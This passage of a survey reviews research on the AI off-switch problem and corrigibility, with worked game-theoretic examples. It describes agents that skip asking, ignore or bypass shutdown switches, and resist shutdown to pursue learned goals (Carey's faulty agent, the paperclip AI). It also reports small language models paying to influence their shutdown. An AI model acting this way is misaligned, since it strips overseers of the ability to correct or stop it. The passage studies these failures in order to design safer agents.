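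- **The agent is certain that it will update correctly.** The standard rule, conditionalisation, sets the new probability of a claim to its old probability given the evidence. Computing this is intractable in general, and an advanced agent would know that its own machinery could fail. If Rob, in the 90% case, thought there was a 2% chance of drawing the opposite conclusion from Alice's answer, asking would be worth about 39.7 and Rob would book without asking.
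- **Learning is free.** It must not alter the agent's options or its utilities. But a question can influence the person who answers it, and Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants.

Neth grants that designers could reasonably avoid building agents with unusual attitudes to risk, but considers this a drawback, since many people are sensitive to risk and may want their machines to be too.

The failures of updating matter only if Rob makes the final decision after hearing Alice. If her refusal stops Rob automatically, as a working off switch would, it makes no difference how Rob interprets it. The argument from misleading signals applies even to an automatic switch, and even to a robot that meets all of Good's conditions.

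### A robot that learns from stated preferences

So far, Rob's beliefs about hotels have been taken as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the robot form its beliefs from what the human tells it. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on that message. Here the message is a list of comparisons. In their example, a cook tells the robot which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto, and the robot uses several such answers to estimate how much she would enjoy any other amount. It can then make a new recipe, keep to her best existing one, or propose the new recipe and let her decide.

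The cook is boundedly rational, meaning that she judges each dish with some random error and so may choose the worse of two similar recipes. Benavoli and colleagues object that the human in Wängberg's model is unrealistic because she sometimes minimises her own utility, and that the robot in that model never learns her preferences.

Suppose the robot's best estimate is that the new recipe is 1 unit better than the old one, and the cook's error in judging each dish has a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives the following values, relative to the old recipe.

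| Robot's uncertainty about the difference (standard deviation) | Make the new recipe | Let the cook decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.26 |

The robot defers only in the last case. As in the off-switch game, a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes. But some uncertainty may not be enough to make deferring the best choice, as the middle row shows.

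Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons and estimated the human's utility by one of four methods. One method produced only a single best estimate, like an ordinary neural network, and the robot that used it never deferred. The other three also estimated uncertainty and led to broadly similar decisions. They conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty.

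A human can also look unreliable without making mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that this happens when people must choose between options they cannot compare, because they may choose differently the next time.

Asking may also take time or effort. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns separate penalties to the AI's question and the human's oversight, so a correction must be worth more than both penalties combined. In that game, each side also has information the other lacks.

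### A human who knows less than the robot

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows exactly what the action is worth, but a capable AI may know a great deal that its operator does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference in knowledge can be enough to stop an AI from deferring, even to a human who makes no errors of reasoning.

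In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values.

| User's system | Code made for 1.0 | Code made for 2.0 |
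|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. A user with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, and a user with version 2.0 expects an average payoff of 2 and agrees. The overall average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Users with version 1.0 then get 3 when the code suits them, and they still refuse the code that would crash their computers. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible in this game. The assistant avoids oversight in half of cases because a user who can't see the code would often wrongly refuse it.

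The obvious remedy is to let the assistant describe the code. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is an optimal strategy if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed. In this example, the user would run the code only when it was compatible, for an average of 2. Deferring is also optimal whenever the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't.

Partly remedying a lack of information can reduce oversight. In a variant of the example with three versions of the operating system, a user who can see only the first digit of the version number gets the best result, worth 1, when the assistant always asks. If the user can see the whole number, the best result rises to 4/3, but the assistant must run one type of code without asking to achieve it. The user's better information makes possible a new division of labour with less oversight. Garber and colleagues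 found similar cases in which the assistant asks less because it knows less, or because it can send the human a longer but still limited message. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Two robots with one overseer

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether robots that would each defer when working alone still defer when working alongside each other. They describe a company where two AI agents each control one advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it or ask the marketing manager. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but is noisily rational (β = 1). If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second.

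Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. By the rule above, an agent on its own defers if its estimate is within 0.5 of zero, so both would defer. The first agent's expected utilities are as follows.

| First agent's choice | If the second scraps its campaign | If the second launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Ask | 0.49 | −0.18 |
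| Scrap | 0 | −0.48 |

If the second agent launches, the first does better by launching too. If it asked, the manager might choose to run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way. If the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking. Both launching is therefore the only pure Nash equilibrium, the only pair of definite choices where neither agent would gain by switching alone.

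The agents in this example were barely willing to ask, so a small change was enough to stop them. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for several other ways of combining the two values. Deference survives if the values are added together, because the other agent's contribution then doesn't depend on what the first agent does. Even a fixed bonus for acting together can make deference fail. If an agent expects 0.4 from its own action and a bonus of 0.15 when the other agent also acts, the total of 0.55 is over the limit.

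*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) presents an earlier model of two agents. Surprisingly, for some beliefs about the game, an agent in this model became more likely to seek supervision as the human became less rational.

### Should a robot overrule a mistaken human?

In most of these examples, the robot avoids oversight because it expects this to benefit the human. One could therefore argue that nothing has gone wrong, since few people would, for example, want the car to obey the toddler.

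In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should sometimes disobey. In their model, a human gives a robot a series of orders. The robot treats each order as evidence of what she wants, and can follow it or do something else. If Alice has chosen quiet hotels nine times and then orders a room above a nightclub, the robot can treat the last order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its best estimate of the human's preferences never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and that the two robots behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

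The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues think a model of something as complex as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong in some way, and they recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

Garber and colleagues argue that people may have reason to mind if an assistant avoids shutdown, even if it does so to maximise the human's payoff. The payoff in a model may leave out some of what people care about, so the strategy that maximises it may not be best for them.

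Neth accepts that Rob acts rationally when it books the hotel without asking, and that this looks acceptable if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But Neth takes an example from Russell in which a mistake would do much more damage than a wrong hotel booking. A robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. It is confident that people would approve but thinks they might object by mistake, so it goes ahead without asking.

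The objection therefore succeeds against the view that robots should always obey, but it does not restore the guarantee the off-switch game seemed to offer. Part of the game's appeal was that designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, because the robot would let people stop it when it was wrong. But if people can make mistakes, whether the robot defers to them depends partly on its prior, and Neth sees no reason to think the right prior is easier to specify than the right goal.

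## What happens if the agent starts from the wrong beliefs about human values?

Neth's confident robot stopped asking because Alice's answers might be misleading. But even if Alice never makes a mistake, she cannot correct a robot whose beliefs about her rule out what she is telling it. Soares and colleagues raised a version of this problem in 2015. They accepted that an agent unsure of its utility function may appear to change its preferences as it learns. But it learns by a rule its programmers wrote, which determines what it is trying to find out and what counts as evidence. If that rule is wrong, nothing the agent learns by following it gives it a reason to want a different rule.

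An agent that maximises everyone's internal satisfaction can revise its view of which drug satisfies people most. But it never doubts that satisfaction is what matters, so it still resists when its programmers try to stop it drugging people. This objection is about how such an agent is built and does not refute the theorem about deference.

### How a wrong prior affects Rob

Suppose a hotel booking would be worth −30 to Alice. Rob thinks it is worth either 50 or −30. Alice always answers correctly, but Rob assumes that she gives the wrong answer 1% of the time.

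| Rob's prior probability that the booking is bad | Book without asking | Ask first | Rob's estimate after one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 44.5 | −23 | −30 |
| 0.1% | 49.9 | 49.5 | 43 | −23 |
| 0 | 50 | 49.5 | 50 | 50 |

With a prior of 10%, Rob asks before booking, and one refusal is enough to change its mind. With a prior of 0.1%, Rob books without asking. If something made it listen, two refusals would still outweigh the prior, provided Rob thinks Alice's mistakes are independent. With a prior of zero, no number of refusals changes Rob's mind, because it attributes every one to a mistake.

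If Rob were sure that Alice never made mistakes, asking would be better than booking by 0.03 with the 0.1% prior and equally good with the prior of zero. Theorem 1 therefore still holds, because it concerns the robot's incentive as judged by the robot's own beliefs, right or wrong, but it does not guarantee that the human will be better off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their formal model that the robot's initial beliefs match the distribution from which the human's utility is actually drawn, and they leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

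### Carey's counterexamples

Carey studied this question in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a game in which a human gives orders and the agent decides whether to follow them. The agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50.

In 90% of cases the agent has the correct reward function. In the other 10% its reward function contains a sign error, so it believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The agent does not know that its reward function might be wrong, but it is uncertain about θ and learns about it from the human's orders, which it assumes are almost always the best ones.

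An agent with the correct formula treats an order to take the safe option as evidence that θ is 1, and obeys. The faulty agent believes the risky option is better whatever θ is, so it treats the same order as a mistake and ignores it. Even if the human gives the best possible orders, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch, which the human can use after the agent has started on the risky option but before it pays out. Shutting down is worth 0 to the human. For each version, Carey asks whether any strategy gives the human a positive average payoff.

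| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does | Human's average | Requirement violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | −1.05 | Shut down when told |
| An override forces it to obey | Starts on the risky option, then stops when told | 0.9 | None |
| Override, but the agent can bypass the switch | Takes the bypass | −1.05 | Do not prevent a press; keep successors obedient |
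| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts itself down, as does the correct agent | 0 | Do not cause a press |
| Shutdown pays what the agent expects from continuing, and the bypass costs 0.01 | Stops when told | 0.9 | None |
| The same, but the bypass gains 0.01 | Takes the bypass | −1.05 | Do not prevent a press; keep successors obedient |

The human can get 0.9 by always ordering the safe option first and shutdown second. A correct agent takes the safe option, which is worth 1, while a faulty agent starts on the risky option and then has to stop, which is worth 0. The faulty agent starts on the risky option because it does not expect an order to shut down. But it thinks the human might give one by mistake, so it bypasses the switch if it can do so without losing any value.

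The requirement about successors is relevant because an agent that bypasses the switch is doing something similar to removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. The last two versions use a simple form of utility indifference, and the human's result depends on whether the bypass leaves the agent slightly worse or better off. Carey considered matching the reward for shutdown exactly to the agent's best alternative, but then the agent's choice would often be undefined. Telling it to defer whenever it was indifferent would make it defer in every decision that affected the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

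These examples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be. The negative averages depend on the numbers chosen. If the chance of a sign error were below about 5.9% instead of 10%, the human would gain on average even without an off switch. The examples also don't contradict the theorem about deference, because the faulty agent is not maximising what the human values.

Any design can fail if its code is wrong, but Carey argues that a shutdown button should not depend on designers getting the prior, the reward function and the agent's categories all free of critical errors, because the button is meant for situations in which everything else has failed. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that can override the agent. The agent should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and some small incentive to keep it, even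 if much of the rest of its design is faulty. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system using assistance games, but did not do so.

### Orders that make no sense to the robot

Milli and colleagues found the same kind of failure without a programming error. Their robot scores each option by its features and uses the human's orders to estimate how much weight she gives to each feature. They prove that the robot never follows an order if no set of weights could make the ordered option the best one.

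Suppose three hotels cost 80, 100 and 120, and Alice orders Rob to book the one at 100 because it is quiet. If price is the only feature in Rob's model, the model can explain a preference for cheap or expensive hotels, but neither preference would lead Alice to choose the middle one, so Rob overrules her. If the model also included noise, it could explain her order.

In simulations with ten options, robots whose models left out some of the features the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the true model, but in the long run they still did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

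How the robot learns human values also matters. A simple robot might ignore the prior and pick the weights that make the human's past orders most likely. This robot follows the human's first order whenever any other robot that learns values from orders would. If the human is noisily rational, misjudging how error-prone she is doesn't change how the robot acts. The robot that is optimal when its model is correct has neither property.

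Milli and colleagues use the first of these properties to test for a faulty model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it received no others. If it would have refused more than a few, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations where the robot's model lacked relevant features, robots with this test did better than robots without it.

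Carey objects that the test works only if the robot's model of the world is accurate. Suppose Rob's software treats "confirm" and "cancel" as one action, "reply", and always carries it out by confirming. Rob would predict Alice's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then confirm every booking she tried to cancel.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that such an agent may ignore a shutdown command, citing Milli and colleagues for "feature" and Carey for "bug". It is a feature only if the agent's model is right, and an agent with a wrong model may have no way to tell that the model is wrong.

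### Fully updated deference

A robot that starts out uncertain may also stop deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors, has argued this objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that was supposed to learn human preferences but instead wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, which it does not yet know.

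Suppose the AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it thinks is equally likely to be red or blue. The right colour is worth 100 to it and the wrong colour nothing, so guessing has an expected value of 50. If it lets people shut it down, they will fill the universe with things they value, many of them in their favourite colour, which might be worth 60 to the AI. It would accept shutdown if its only alternative were to guess. But it can also stay on, find out the colour and then make the paperclips, which is worth almost 100, so it resists shutdown. Once it knows the colour, there is nothing more it wants to learn from people.

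The AI may start to resist before it finishes learning, because it can foresee that it will be able to learn the colour later and so already has a reason to protect itself. It also does not have to become certain. In Yudkowsky's account, it stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts. It then does whatever is best on average, as Russell's machine would if it had no prospect of further evidence.

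Part of this objection concerns the theorem's scope. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a single decision and left sequences of decisions to future work. A refusal in their game blocks only one action, whereas shutdown in a longer game could prevent everything the robot might do later. If Alice's only way to refuse a hotel were to switch Rob off for good, then even with the right goal, Rob would have a reason to stay on and look for a better hotel. Letting her reject one hotel at a time would remove that reason.

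The rest of the objection, which concerns building the agent, is that uncertainty doesn't protect people when they need it, after the AI has settled on the wrong values. In the paperclip example, people decide by their own values, while the AI is trying to satisfy something else. An AI that had learned human values correctly would also have nothing left to learn, but its refusal to defer would do much less harm.

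A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is information left to gain. But the commenter does not find the problem of fully updated deference "very compelling" and doubts the approach for other reasons.

### How defenders of assistance games reply

Astral Codex Ten also published a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where much of the work on assistance games began. Russell mainly replies that the paperclip example depends on an absurd prior. He argues that the AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. He would start with a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, and let the AI gradually learn what people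 want.

Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule anyone can now state would leave the AI far from true human values, even after it had gathered all the evidence it thought worth having. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky's argument works if an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing would correct, and that Russell's works otherwise.

A broad prior would help with possibilities that the designers hadn't thought of. It would move Rob out of the bottom row of the table, where no refusal can change its mind. But Carey points out that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers would have to use approximations, which bring back the risk of error. The agent also needs a rule for inferring values from behaviour. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, describes frowning and cursing at the keyboard as he writes and rewrites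 his article, and asks whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles. A learner that interpreted behaviour this way could go wrong however broad its prior was. Soares and colleagues made a similar objection in 2015.

Benavoli and colleagues assume in their signalling game that the human and the robot both know the prior, but they consider this unlikely in practice. They ask whether designers could use what they know about human utility to build priors that favour deferring, especially when the stakes are high, but leave the question open.

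Russell's second reply is that an AI that is still uncertain will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He treats "do nothing and keep observing" as another action the AI might propose. If people might object to it, for example because the AI is blocking a railway line or using scarce resources, the AI has a reason to ask them. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem. This works for an AI that is unsure about what people actually want, but the paperclip AI is unsure only about the colour, so it would ask people only about that.

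Russell also rejects the complaint that learning human values only replaces the problem of specifying the values with the problem of specifying how to learn them. He compares it to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he sees this as progress towards an AI that nobody needs to stop, rather than one that lets people stop it.

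Finally, Russell argues that the AI does not have to learn human values perfectly. If the utility function it learns differs from the true one by 0.1%, and people therefore get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. This 0.1% error is small by definition because it is measured in lost utility, but a small error in the specification can cause a large loss. Carey's faulty reward function differs from the correct one by a single sign, and when θ is 1 it leads the agent to choose an outcome worth −50 that it values at 54.

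## Can different preferences keep an agent from interfering with its button?

An assistance game protects people only if the machine is learning about the right values. Thornley wanted a safeguard that would still work if the agent's goals were wrong. He proposes dropping one of the conditions in his theorems, that the agent's preferences are complete, so that the agent has no preference about how long it runs. Other researchers keep complete preferences and give the agent a goal of deferring to humans, or even of shutting down.

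### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

If Thornley's fact-finding agent has a preferential gap between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 5, it may still have no preference between them when the short one gains a fourth fact.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. They want to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

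1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The first part makes the agent useful, since it still prefers more facts to fewer. The second removes the motive to keep itself running, since the agent never prefers a trajectory for being longer. The agent's preferences are incomplete, so Thornley's Second and Third Theorems do not apply to it.

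Under the First Theorem's conditions, such an agent has no reason either to interfere with the button or to leave it alone, so one might expect it to decide at random whether to disable the button.

### Why a POST agent should not pay to stay on

Thornley and colleagues answer that agents in the real world rarely choose between two certain trajectories. Almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, and interfering usually means giving something up. They argue that an agent that makes this sacrifice to change the chances is like a person who chooses to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. If the person cared about the result, they could have picked the option they preferred instead of tossing the coin. Thornley and colleagues expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour.

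Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions together lead an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) compare such an agent to an expected utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect those probabilities. This kind of agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

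A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives the example of an AI drafting a speech for a mayor. The draft will receive a score out of 10, and the AI may be shut down early or late. The AI can spend time making an early shutdown less likely, but this leaves less time for the draft.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
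| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time changing them | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would make late shutdown more likely, because it scores higher when shutdown comes late. A neutral agent would not, because it would lose a point by doing so whether shutdown came early or late, and it gives no weight to the higher chance of late shutdown.

A neutral agent also differs from one with utility indifference, which plans as if nobody will press the button. The neutral agent plans for the 60% chance of an early shutdown, which it treats as outside its control, so it has a reason to get a decent draft ready in time.

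The step from POST to neutrality depends on further premises, and Thornley and colleagues call their argument for it "somewhat speculative". One premise is that an agent with no preference between two prospects will dislike giving something up to shift probability from one to the other. Another is that resisting shutdown always means giving something up, in the sense that for every way of resisting, the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every possible length and better at one or more.

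This second premise has the same weakness as Holtman's design, in which the agent leaves the button alone only if interfering reduces production. A neutral agent would take the button apart if using the parts for something else let it do better work no matter how long it ran before shutdown. People would then lose their button even though the agent was not trying to stay on.

### How to train an agent to choose at random

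Thornley and colleagues train agents with a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same small environment many times and collects coins, which stand in for useful work. In each run it can choose a short trajectory or press a button that delays shutdown. The more often it has already chosen a length in the current series of runs, the less it earns for choosing that length again. In run i, a coin of value c earns

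λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect at that length, makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding initially.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects the best coins for the length it chooses. The first run earns 1. In the second, repeating the first run's length earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, while switching earns 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05. After four long runs in a row, a fifth long run would earn 0.81 and a short run would earn about 1.23.

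Every run looks the same to the agent, so it can't count runs and alternate between lengths, and it does best by choosing a length at random. Over two runs, always choosing the long trajectory earns about 1.95, while tossing a fair coin earns about 2.00 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, the policies that earn the most on average choose all lengths equally often and collect as much as possible at each length.

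They measure these two kinds of success separately:

- **Neutrality** is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l). With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
- **Usefulness** is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available at the length it chose. An agent that collects a coin worth 2 in a short run scores 1 if that was the best coin it could reach in time, even if a longer run would have given it a coin worth 3.

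The Neutrality score measures only how randomly an agent chooses between shorter and longer lives. A separate test is needed to find out whether the agent would refuse to give something up for a longer life.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, a simple agent moved around a grid with three coins. Shutdown came after 4 steps, or after 8 if the agent pressed the delay button. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and collected the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't.

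Designers of more advanced agents may not know m, the most an agent could achieve at each length. In another grid, Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by m and varied how much one trajectory was worth relative to the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one trajectory was worth ten times as much as the other. With two lengths, a score of 0.5 means that the agent still chooses the less common length about 11% of the time.

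Cullen and colleagues then used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many grids, and tested the networks on new grids. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training question described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. The test used 500 questions about new kinds of task.

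| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural network (PPO), new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Neural network (A2C), new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

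Cullen and colleagues were surprised to find that neural networks trained with DReST were more useful than ordinary agents on new grids, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. They suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

These scores show that DReST produces the random choices it rewards. A harder test is whether agents trained this way will refuse to give something up to influence shutdown, since DReST does not train that refusal directly. In an early test, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer, and so reduce oversight, 91% of the time before training and 47% after. But 47% is about what we would expect from a model that had only learned to choose at random.

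The later tests are more informative. They used 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech, in which paying always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Share of questions where paying was the likelier answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, then 0.30 | 59%, then 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42, then 0.23 | 53%, then 0% |

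Both models ended well below 0.5, so training did more than make their answers random. But a fully neutral agent would never pay, and these models would still pay in roughly a quarter of cases if they chose each answer with the probability they assigned to it.

In further tests, Qwen mostly behaved as the theory predicts. It favoured influencing shutdown when that improved its score at every length, and was about equally likely to influence it or not when doing so carried no penalty. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when that would have improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had learned a cruder rule.

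### Could someone exploit the gaps?

A traditional argument for complete preferences is that an agent without them can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the fact-finding agent is about to follow a short trajectory with 4 facts. Someone offers to swap it for a long one with 5. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The same person then offers a short trajectory with 3 facts in exchange for the long one, and again the agent may accept. It would then end up with 3 facts when it could have had 4 in the same time. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because the person making the offers could charge for each swap.

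The agent can avoid this loss, but if it accepted or refused each offer with equal probability, it would take the loss a quarter of the time. It could avoid it by choosing a whole plan at the start and sticking to it, since no sensible plan ends with 3 facts when another of the same length ends with 4. It could also refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. DReST should encourage such habits, because an agent gets less reward if it finishes a short run with fewer coins than it could have collected.

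Under the second kind of protection, an agent that has given up the short trajectory with 4 facts will always keep the long one with 5 rather than accept the short one with 3. It then acts as if it preferred the longer trajectory, at least in that choice. Protecting the agent from exploitation can therefore bring back some of the preferences about length that POST removes.

The problem should be smaller in deployment if Thornley's theorem applies. As long as the probabilities of the different lengths stay fixed, a neutral agent ranks its options by expected utility, so its preferences have no gaps to exploit. An exploiter would have to change those probabilities. The agent would not give up anything to prevent this, but Thornley set out to design an agent that does not mind other people changing when it shuts down.

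### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad objects that an agent often should prefer longer trajectories, because it can use the extra time to do more good. In his example, a game lasts 2 steps unless the agent presses a button that adds 3 more. The agent can ignore the button and collect what it can in 2 steps, or press it and have time to collect both coins in the grid. An ordinary agent tends to learn to press the button, while a DReST agent switches between the two options at random.

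Suppose the short game yields 1 coin and the long game yields 2. The ordinary agent collects 2 coins and the DReST agent averages 1.5, yet both have a perfect Usefulness score. If the long game yielded 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the DReST agent would average 50.5. There is no limit to how many coins the DReST agent can lose, but with two equally likely game lengths it never loses more than half of what it could have collected.

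Thorstad compares the DReST agent to someone who reasons that they should not pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they would be better off not having paid. This reasoning ignores the effect of paying on the chance of jail. Similarly, an agent that does as well as possible at each length ignores its power to choose a better length.

He is right about the measure, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness. But the outcomes in his example are certain, and in that case a POST agent chooses at random how long it runs. In deployment, where outcomes are uncertain, Thornley expects it to act like an ordinary maximiser that cannot affect how long it runs. In the speech example, such an agent would write the best speech it could instead of tossing a coin, and would give up half a point of expected score by leaving the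 chances of shutdown alone. People could also let it run longer if they wanted.

Neutrality still makes agents somewhat less useful, because an agent may be the first to notice that a task needs more time. Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when influencing it would have improved its work, which is the kind of loss Thorstad has in mind. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how well neutral agents perform overall, with no adjustment for length. Thorstad also argues that nobody can say whether this loss is worth accepting without knowing how likely agents are to resist shutdown.

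### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's agent, which puts deference first among its goals, plays Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, in a form where the assistant can send messages to the human. Nayebi defines the agent's five utilities as follows. The example weights in the last column satisfy the theorem's conditions when the task is worth between −10 and 10.

| Utility | How the agent scores | Example weight |
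|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 73 |
| Switch access | Loses up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works | 50 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement it makes is true, −1 otherwise | 42 |
| Caution | Loses up to 1 for affecting what people or the agent could later achieve | 41 |
| Task | The value of the outcome, from −10 to 10 | 1 |

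If the agent acts without waiting, its deference score falls from 1 to −1, so it loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. In return it could gain at most 84 points for truthfulness, 41 for caution and 20 for the task, a total of 145. Waiting leaves the switch working, so acting alone cannot score higher on switch access. The agent therefore waits, whatever the task is worth and whatever it believes about the human's judgement. The other weights work similarly. For example, they ensure that no gain on the task can outweigh an irreversible effect above a chosen size, here half the maximum penalty.

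Nayebi's agent avoids the failures that Garber and colleagues found, in which an assistant stops asking because the human knows too little. In their example about deleting files, it would always ask, even when it could not describe its code and the user would do better on average if it sometimes went ahead without asking. If it could describe the code, its task utility would give it a reason to describe it.

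The guarantee extends to agents that have learned their utilities imperfectly. In the one-step game, the chance of a failure (not waiting, lying or having an irreversible effect) is at most C × ε. Here ε combines the agent's shortfall in planning with four times the largest error in its total utility, and C depends on the margins between the weights. With the example weights, C is about 3, so the bound is about 3% when ε is 0.01 and guarantees nothing when ε is above 0.33. The total utility runs from −216 to 125, so the errors must be very small relative to that range for the bound to be useful. A designer could choose weights with wider margins, but the bound would still depend on the largest error in any situation, including situations that never came up in training.

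Nayebi presents this as progress because it turns the remaining difficulty into an ordinary machine learning problem of covering enough cases and generalising from them. He also extends the guarantee to games with many steps and to agents that create other agents. The guarantee does not cover agents that an attacker has modified. He proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever stop being corrigible, although corrigibility can be checked over a limited period.

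An agent can manipulate people with true statements, so in the version published in 2026, Nayebi also requires the agent to avoid changing the chance that someone presses the switch. Talking a person out of pressing it would count against the agent even if everything it said were true. The agent also loses points for altering its own utilities or getting someone else to alter them.

An agent with these utilities is obedient but not necessarily beneficial. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm on average and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible. To show that his agent leaves people no worse off, he has to assume Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance (the human stops the agent when they should) and caution (stopping it is safe).

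### Agents that seek shutdown

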